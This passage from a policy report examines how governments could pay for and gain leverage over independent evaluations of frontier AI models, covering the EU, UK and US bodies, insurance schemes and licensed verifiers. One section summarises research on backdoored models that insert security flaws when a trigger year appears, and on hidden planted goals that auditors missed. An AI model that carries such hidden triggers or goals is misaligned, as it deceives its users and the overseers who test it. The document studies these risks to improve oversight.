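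The Commission's influence over developers comes from the AI Act. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check that its developer is obeying the Act or to investigate a serious risk. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply, reduce the risk or restrict the model's availability. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August, The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, or about 66 times the value of the tender.

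Enforcement still takes skilled people and the will to resist political pressure. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned in 2025 that most member states were "almost broke" and losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in industry. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also mentions an American executive order that threatened tariffs on countries that fine US technology companies. A similar threat persuaded Britain to pay more for medicines.

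### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and tests models with its own staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Brundage and colleagues say it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers do.

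The American counterpart, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the department's website, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the centre's leaders had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office.

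Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior staff to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear that the White House could tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the agency more money and attention.

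NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's main job as unclassified testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by May 2026. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still pressing Meta in June to submit its models for review.

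The American centre also buys some of its tests. SecureBio (2026) says it won a contract from the centre to carry out evaluations of biological threats before it won the European contract.

The centre can test some models without an agreement with their developers. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had released the model's files for anyone to download. Testers can run such a model on their own computers for as long as they like, but so can everyone else, and a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

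### Thirty days before release

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how models are tested under Executive Order 14409. National security agencies build classified tests of hacking ability, and a model that scores above a secret threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer to hand the model over for up to 30 days before any release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Thirty days would be longer than the few days or weeks that private evaluators usually get.

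The Federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also points out that the government hasn't published any criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The detailed rules are also secret. The White House finished them in August but hadn't published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that they cover only closed models, which developers don't let others download. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

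Developers had good reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. By late June the administration had issued an export control order against Anthropic, and the company had responded by withdrawing its Mythos and Fable models. The White House then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. In July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

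The government got these concessions without buying an evaluation. OpenAI had just seen what a legal order could do to a competitor, which probably made the request hard to refuse.

### America tests first

On 24 September 2026 Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also gave the reason "Because they’re American companies".

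Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. The company said that only a group of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in other countries. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

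The dispute was brief. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give the British early access (summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)).

One short episode, which reporters pieced together largely from unnamed officials, is limited evidence. Developers had let the institute test models before release for years, and the interruption may have done little harm if nobody in Britain could use Mythos 5.1 anyway. But the institute's larger budget and staff of testers than its American counterpart's did not get it access. It had no legal right to the model, and the developer had to consider a government that could block its exports. The British government would have had the same problem even if it had been the country's only buyer of evaluations.

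### Developers as customers

Governments are also giving developers reasons to buy evaluations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs it gets the benefit of the doubt on compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, including after release. Brundage and colleagues report that many developers had signed by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

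The code makes an allowance for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. A public body that hired most of the few hundred specialists could accidentally weaken the code, because more signatories could truthfully say that no qualified evaluator was available.

The Illinois law will add to this demand when its annual audits begin in 2028. If six developers each need one audit a year, and each audit takes 20 people four months, the work would require the equivalent of 40 full-time staff, or about one in eight people in the field if it has 300. An audit of a company's practices also needs people who understand management and security, so ordinary audit firms could supply some of the staff. They would be less useful for testing whether a model can help to build a weapon.

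This demand helps a government because evaluators who expect steady work can hire and train people, and developers bear the cost. But the Commission now buys evaluations from the same small group of evaluators to which its code sends developers, and that will tend to push up fees. A developer can also pay more than a public body with €0.5 million a year for each type of danger.

### The five conditions in this market

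A public buyer has the most power over evaluators that have no other worthwhile customer, but today's evaluators have several. SecureBio sells to both the EU and the US, and METR can rely on its donors. Even if one government became the only buyer in its own country, evaluators could still work for foreign governments, and their staff could take jobs at developers.

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres as evaluators, such as those run by the nonprofit MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have fewer alternatives to government work because their agreements with the agencies that sponsor them restrict what they can do for others. They therefore don't depend on developers for money, though their employees could still resign and join a developer.

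A buyer must also be able to refuse a bad offer. The British institute can, because its own staff could do the work. The Commission is mostly buying tools and advice over three years, so it is in less of a hurry than a government that needs a model evaluated before launch. But it would struggle to replace its contractors, because FAR.AI is working on two of the six lots and the weapons consortium includes one of the few organisations that specialise in testing models for biological dangers.

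Governments can specify some of what they want from an evaluation, but they can check less of the work. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators define dangers and score results in different ways, and often don't make clear what would count as a fail. To settle some of this, the Commission is paying its contractors to propose thresholds. Checking the work is harder because repeating a test requires the developer's cooperation. The American tests also use benchmarks that outside experts aren't allowed to see, so those experts can't check them for errors.

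The other two conditions are that the developer faces consequences for a bad result and is not free to refuse access. The three governments differ most on these conditions.

| Public body | Money for evaluation | How it gets access to closed models | What it can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | About €3 million a year for outside contractors | Legal power to evaluate | Seek limits on its availability and fine the developer |
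| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | The developer agrees | Tell the developer and publish its findings |
| US government | $10 million a year for CAISSI, plus whatever the NSA spends | The developer agrees, often under pressure | Use export controls or ask for a limited release |

The institute with the largest known budget has the weakest powers. The comparison is rough, because the €3 million excludes the AI Office's own staff and the NSA may spend a lot. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to say how well they work. But the table gives no evidence that a government gains power over developers by spending more on evaluations. Only the Commission has a legal right to test a closed model, and that right comes from the AI Act.

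The present market therefore fails the test on other customers and on access, except where the AI Act applies, and gives mixed results on the rest. A government could hire testers so that it could refuse bad offers, and pay for better standards, but it can't buy a right of access in the same way.

### When many evaluators help a government

A public buyer gains a lot from having many evaluators. Few organisations understand both nuclear weapons and computer hacking, so the Commission could buy each kind of expertise separately. It can also ask one evaluator to check another's work. Evaluators can also support one another. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, set up the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on standards. If its members all refused to work without a minimum level of access, a developer would find it harder to avoid giving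 that access by switching evaluators.

Developers that want a lenient evaluator may not have much choice yet. Each type of danger has few specialists. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators have more potential work than they can take on, so they choose the jobs they expect to learn most from. As consultancies and audit firms enter the market, developers will be able to shop around more easily.

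Suppose a public evaluator finds that a new model will help someone attack a power station, and recommends a delay. The developer can hire another evaluator on a confidential contract and publish that evaluator's milder report, rely on its own tests, or give the public evaluator two days with the next model instead of two weeks. If the government made itself the only lawful buyer of outside evaluations, the developer could no longer hire a milder evaluator, but it could still use its own tests or cut back access.

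A drawback of a single public buyer is that it would control what evaluators tested and published. Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditing under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and partly to avoid giving one institution control of all AI oversight. A government could get around the staffing problem by paying private evaluators, but it would still have that control. When the American centre stopped publishing its reports, METR and the British institute could carry on. If one public body had held every contract, a decision to stop publishing could have left the public with only the developers' own results.

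### Common methods and report formats

A public buyer with little power over developers could still set standards for evaluators. It could require the evaluators it pays to follow the same procedure and report results in the same format. Other customers might then adopt that procedure and format, as American agencies copied the Orange Book's grades into their tenders.

The European tender is a practical test of this idea, since the Commission is paying for a standard procedure and a reporting template. Its contractors have other clients, and using one method for all of them would be cheaper. SecureBio's work includes measuring how well human experts do on the same questions as the models. Those comparisons take a lot of work, so other buyers would have a good reason to reuse them if the Commission allowed it.

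Evaluators can also influence the buyer. SecureBio is fitting its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. This is sensible if the test is good, and it saves the Commission from paying for a new one, but it also gives SecureBio an interest in keeping the test there.

The Commission's private tests and the NSA's classified benchmarks can't become common standards, because other evaluators can't use them while they are secret, and developers could train their models to pass them if they were published. Procedures, such as how long testers should keep trying to get past a model's safeguards, are easier to share than test questions. But governments may disagree about whose procedure to use. CAISI's official duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it might resist a European format that it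 considered too demanding.

A government doesn't need to be the only buyer to do any of this. The Commission is getting its template for a small part of a €9 million tender. If developers adopt the template, it will probably be because the Commission can use it to judge whether they are obeying the AI Act. Britain could spend far more on a better template but couldn't make developers fill it in.

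A common format could make weak evaluations easier to spot. Evaluators could state which version of the model they tested, for how many days, whether they saw the model's reasoning, who paid them and whether the developer could edit the report. A government can require all of this in its contract with an evaluator, but a list of other evaluators the developer hired and never mentioned would have to come from the developer, because only the developer knows who they were.

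## Proposed ways to give a public payer more leverage

Developers hire their own evaluators, so each can hire several and mention only the most favorable one. In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that a federal body assign the auditors instead.

### A clearinghouse that developers could decline to join

The proposed Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would also help new audit firms get started. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the plan, would leave the auditing to private firms under government oversight, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and less expert.

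Like a factory in Gujarat today, a developer that joined would pay for its audit but couldn't pick the auditor. The clearinghouse could send less work to a careless auditor or withdraw its accreditation, and its rules could specify what an audit has to cover. But it wouldn't be the auditors' only customer, because developers outside the scheme could still choose their own auditors.

Voluntary membership takes away much of the clearinghouse's power. A developer that expects a bad result has the most to gain by staying out, and the scheme then loses its fee. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year for $60 million of auditing. If two leave, the clearinghouse must raise the fee for the other four to $15 million or cut a third of the work, and a higher fee could drive out another developer. Auditors would no longer depend on the companies they examine, but the clearinghouse would depend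 on those companies' fees and so have some reason to keep them happy.

A voluntary scheme can work if developers lose something by staying out. There are only about half a dozen frontier developers, so everyone would notice who was missing, and a customer might assume the worst about a company that refused an audit its competitors had accepted. If joining costs a developer $10 million in fees and an expected $20 million in delays, it will join when membership is worth more than $30 million to it. Large customers, courts or Congress could make membership worth that much, but the clearinghouse couldn't do so by paying auditors.

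### A fund paid for by developers

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by the paper's estimate.

That range is for a single company. The top companies' capital spending ran from $19 billion to $100 billion, and 0.05 per cent of that is $9.5 million to $50 million. Six companies would therefore pay between $57 million and $300 million a year. At €125,000 each, the cost assumed earlier for the European tender, 300 specialists would cost €37.5 million. Even with $57 million, the fund could employ everyone who now works on outside evaluations, so its main difficulty would be finding more people to hire.

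A fund of this size could become the main customer for evaluators and turn down careless ones. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors, so that none worked with the same developer for too long, and give them a protected way to report interference. But they want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, providing the initial money. The fund would be a private single payer that contributors could leave.

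A government could make the contribution a compulsory levy, so that developers couldn't stop paying after a bad report. A levy based on capital spending would collect little from developers that rent their computers, so the formula would need to account for them. A levy also wouldn't give anyone the right to test a model, so a company that spends $100 billion on data centres could pay $50 million and still allow only two days of testing.

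Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany, where more than 20 business owners set up a boiler inspection association after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. Those owners had a strong interest in honest inspections, because a faulty boiler could destroy their own buildings. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people with no connection to its developer.

Developers may also create their own testing body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed in July that such a body resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. If customers accepted the body's results, developers would need a public payer's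 evaluators less.

### Research centres that work for the government

The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use federally funded research centres as evaluators would apply to the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409. The centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services after an outside assessment.

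These centres have few other customers, but the plan wouldn't compel a developer to take part. The centres would be independent of developers but not of the Defense Department, because a centre that annoyed the department could lose much of its income. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor takes time and money. Time may be harder to spare than money, because at most 30 days are available for the tests.

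Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks the US government could get access for private evaluators without a new law. It would tell developers that it wanted evaluators inside their companies, with access to internal messages, logs and executives, and the developers would agree rather than risk a fight. Some of these evaluators could later become federally funded research centres. Leicht calls this approach "objectionable" as a way to govern but sees no better one available soon. It might well work while a White House cares about the results, but an evaluator could lose access as soon as officials lost interest or wanted a favour from the developer.

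### Licensed verifiers competing for business

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The nonprofit Fathom has turned a similar idea into model legislation for "independent verification organisations". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a scheme that companies opt into to earn a trusted signal and clearer legal protection. Supporters say private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards faster.

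Several American governments have taken up the idea:

| Place | What it has done |
|---|---|
| Connecticut | Passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court |
| California | Passed a law with criteria for designating verifiers, and another that creates a register of AI auditors |
| Virginia | Told a state commission to study the model |
| US Congress | Received the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers |

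Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, California's bill on verifiers, on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, incorrectly says that the bill failed. The version it describes would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits. Under the companion law, only registered auditors may conduct the audits that state law requires from January 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association opposed them, saying they would fragment the rules.

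A government that licenses verifiers can set minimum standards for their work. It can also create consequences for developers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make verification compulsory and have verifiers report to federal overseers. But the developer would typically still choose and pay the verifier, which is why AI Frontiers objects to these schemes.

The experience of hospital accreditors and security laboratories supports this objection. Governments approved both, yet many accreditors missed serious faults. Hadfield answers that the government holds private regulators to account and can revoke their licences. That threat works only if officials can recognise a bad verifier and are willing to close it, and critics of the Common Criteria knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Connecticut's limit of five verifiers wouldn't prevent shopping around, because a developer that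 could try all five in secret would probably find one to pass it.

A state could fix much of this by assigning the verifiers and requiring developers to disclose every one they had approached. Verifiers would then have less reason to win over developers and would compete to impress the state, which is the kind of competition the model's supporters are counting on to keep standards up to date.

### Insurers with money at risk

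AI Frontiers would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. A lenient auditor keeps its fee even if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the damage. The insurer would therefore have a reason to commission a thorough evaluation, or to refuse cover until the developer allowed one. If the law banned the release of uninsured models, refusing cover could block a release, as a regulator's refusal would.

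Insurance also restores the two-party deal that is missing when a government buys evaluations, because the developer needs coverage and the insurer can demand safety measures in return. An insurer that covers several developers might pay for tests that no single developer would fund alone. A post from the same institute, LawAI, compares this to a company that insures most of the houses in a neighbourhood and so gains more from a shared safety measure than any one household does.

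An insurer may spend too little on audits if an accident could cause far more damage than its policy covers. Suppose a developer's policy covers the first $1 billion of damage, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs $50 billion. The insurer expects to pay $20 million a year on average. It would spend $3 million a year on an audit that halved the risk, because that would save it $10 million. It wouldn't spend $30 million, even though halving the risk would save society $500 million a year on average. The developer may not care enough about the other $49 billion if paying it would bankrupt the company.

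Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among the conditions that determine whether insurance reduces harm or only spreads its cost, and gives past examples of both. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurers can easily price a danger that could affect the whole world at once.

Insurers would need evaluators in any case. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what customers use them for, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check this.

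A government could insure developers against losses above the limit of private insurance and charge them premiums. It would then have a contract with each developer and its own money at stake, and its refusal to insure a developer would matter to that developer. A public insurer would therefore resemble a national health payer more closely than a public buyer of evaluations would. However, taxpayers would have to pay the shortfall if premiums were too low.

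### Which tests a public body should run itself

The proposals so far mostly leave testing to organisations outside the government. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at who audits nine industries, mostly in the United States. They scored each industry on how uncertain its risks were, how much it could harm outsiders, how costly it was to check and how secret the necessary information was. They also measured how far a few companies dominated the market.

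Public bodies tended to do more of the work where these scores were high. In aviation, they help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge the results. For radio devices, which are less dangerous and far more numerous, private auditors do most of this work and public bodies check the auditors.

Stein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in testing for the most serious dangers, especially where testers need to see inside a model or handle secret information. Supervised private firms could audit company management and security, and run standard tests that only need a model's answers. Testing for a single danger might require a team of up to a dozen people.

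By one estimate, a country such as the US would need hundreds of public staff. The estimate was based partly on scaling other industries' staffing to the revenue of American generative AI, then about $25 billion a year. Scaled this way, the 1,800 people who oversee aviation safety would correspond to 600 to 900 for AI. But the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic alone by July 2026, four times as much. The same calculation would now give 2,400 to 3,600 people, many times the size of the existing field. The number of new models and dangers is probably a better guide to staffing needs than revenue.

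Stein and colleagues say that they describe how industries divide the work and didn't measure which division is most effective. Their findings still give a reason to doubt that one public buyer should handle every kind of audit in the same way. Stein and colleagues would fund the system with public money and industry fees, and guarantee access by law.

### Buying the models instead

When a government buys an AI model, it buys from the developer, so it can refuse to pay unless the developer adopts a safety measure, much as a health payer can with a hospital.

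The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, issued new terms for AI contracts at the end of September 2026. They took effect on 19 October, and officials can add them to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the government may run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may stop using it at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that makes a model materially more biased, less accurate or less well guarded. This reporting requirement addresses a weakness of security certificates, which can go out of date as soon as a company changes its product.

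The terms are weaker than the GSA's draft in some respects. After receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, the GSA limited the terms to AI that the government buys, so contractors can use other models internally. Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model's answers accurate, and the GSA dropped the draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". But the power to suspend a model is stronger than in the draft, which allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem.

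The GSA has also announced a partnership with the federal AI standards centre to develop ways of testing models before agencies use them. These arrangements give the government a contractual right to test the models it buys, but not new models that developers haven't yet offered it. They also don't give it the deeper access that some safety tests require.

The government's threat to stop buying AI is also weak. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with four frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each, according to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman. If the department spent the maximum $400 million with those two in a single year, that would be 0.4 per cent of their combined $100 billion in revenue. By comparison, American hospitals expected about 25 per cent of their income from the federal health department when they had to desegregate to join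 Medicare. Other agencies also buy AI, so the government's share is higher than 0.4 per cent, but it would have to be many times higher to give the government similar leverage.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The Defense Department tested its influence in early 2026. It wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were split.

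Anthropic was prepared to lose the contract, which was a small part of its business. The supply-chain label was a much bigger threat because it could also cost the company sales to defence contractors. As in Medicare's drug negotiations, the government's strongest leverage came from a legal power that went well beyond the purchase. Competition among developers also helped the government, since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days.

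The department was trying to remove limits that Anthropic regarded as safety measures. Whether or not those limits were wise, a government can use its buying power to loosen a developer's safeguards as easily as to tighten them. A public body that wanted safer models would need some protection from other parts of the government that wanted fewer restrictions.

### Safer cars for federal agencies

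A small customer has sometimes changed a whole industry. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA) to set safety standards for the cars that federal agencies bought. The GSA's first list, for 1967 models, had 17 requirements, including padded dashboards, steering columns that gave way in a crash, and brakes with a back-up circuit. Federal agencies bought a small fraction of the nine million or so cars sold in the US each year, but manufacturers put much of this equipment in the cars they sold to everyone.

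One reason is that a separate production line for government cars would have been expensive. The requirements were also physical features that a buyer could inspect. Manufacturers also had good reason to expect a law, because car safety became a national scandal in 1965 and 1966. Congress made safety standards compulsory for all new cars in 1966, and the first standards drew heavily on the GSA's list. It is impossible to know how much manufacturers would have done for the government's business alone.

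An AI developer can give one customer a different product more easily than a carmaker can. Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. So a safeguard the government asks for may not reach other customers, especially if it would irritate them. Purchasing terms are more likely to spread if they concern how a developer trains or tests a model, since all its customers then benefit from the same work. Purchasing terms could also give Congress a tested set of rules to copy, as the GSA's list did for cars.

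The table compares the proposals against the five conditions for leverage. For licensed verifiers, the payer is the developer.

| Proposal | Evaluators have no better customer | Payer can refuse | Payer can specify and check the work | Developer faces consequences | Access doesn't depend on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse with opt-in fees | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Pooled fund | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
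| Federal research centres | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Licensed verifiers | No | Yes, including strict ones | Partly | If a law creates them | If a law requires it |
| Compulsory insurance | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Government purchase of models | Doesn't apply | Partly | Partly | Small | For models it buys |

The clearinghouse, the fund and the research centres would all give the payer more leverage over evaluators. Congress could combine any of them with a compulsory audit, but the payer's leverage over developers would then come from the law.

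### Findings that suit the government

A payer with that much control could also do harm. Dillingham and colleagues worry about models with a hidden loyalty to whoever is in power. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to add security flaws when told it was 2024. In another test, auditors looking for a goal that researchers had planted in a model found it only when they could examine the model's internal files and training data. A team that could only question the model failed to find it.

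The US agencies that could run such tests all belong to the executive branch, which also awards contracts, controls chip exports and can bring competition cases against developers. It has much more reason to look for a model that secretly favours China than for one that secretly favours the president. Dillingham and colleagues have no example of a president demanding such a model. They want Congress to set up its own technical team, with a legal right to test the models the government uses, and to publish the results where possible. Adding a second public tester would lose some of the simplicity of a sole payer, but the two testers would answer to different politicians.

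The choice of evaluators can also become political. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, which include METR, rely on the same few donors and share staff with one another and with the industry.

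Public money would make evaluators less dependent on those donors. But an evaluator that loses one donor today can look for another, whereas if the government were the only payer and rejected an evaluator for its politics, that evaluator would probably have to close. Published criteria for choosing evaluators and a right of appeal would make it harder for the government to do this quietly.

Secrecy makes political interference harder to spot. In September 2026 the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing federal agencies for details of how they test frontier models (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government released 132 pages, which revealed very little according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). A payer can keep its test questions secret and still publish its procedures, the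 results and the reasons for its decisions.

### One method and one budget

If one payer writes the standard test, every evaluator may miss the same danger, which is a serious risk in a young field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public, according to the center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

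The payer can reduce this risk by assigning several evaluators to each model and letting them use different methods. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. If two work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²), and with three it is about 94 per cent. If they all use the same method and miss the same flaws, the chance could stay at 60 per cent. The public gets this benefit only if the payer publishes every report.

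AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on each developer to admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company. The field has a few hundred specialists, and assigning three to every model would quickly occupy them all, so a payer might use several evaluators only for the most dangerous capabilities.

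Dependence on one budget is harder to fix. England's government expected to save money by closing the Audit Commission, and closing an AI payer could look like an equally easy saving in a year without accidents. If the payer supported 300 specialists and lost half its budget, about 150 would need other work, and developers could hire them at once. A compulsory levy would provide steadier income than a yearly vote on public spending. Multi-year contracts would also help if they ended at different times.

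Foundations could also keep paying for evaluations. Evaluators could then hold out for somewhat higher fees, because the public body would no longer be the only buyer. That is a small loss for a government that wants more evaluators anyway, and foundation funding would leave someone able to test models and publish the results if the public body stopped.

Assignment and steady funding wouldn't remove every pressure on an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that independence rules can't deal with the hope of future access, which may make an evaluator more lenient with a developer. The hope of a well-paid job at the developer poses the same problem. A payer could ban evaluators from joining a company they had recently tested, though some people would then refuse to become evaluators.

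Re-checks kept assigned auditors honest in the Gujarat experiment. They would also guard against a payer that wanted a particular answer, provided that someone other than the payer ran them. Congress's proposed technical team could repeat a sample of the tests each year and publish any differences. It would need its own legal right of access, because a developer happy with the first result would have no reason to let anyone check it.
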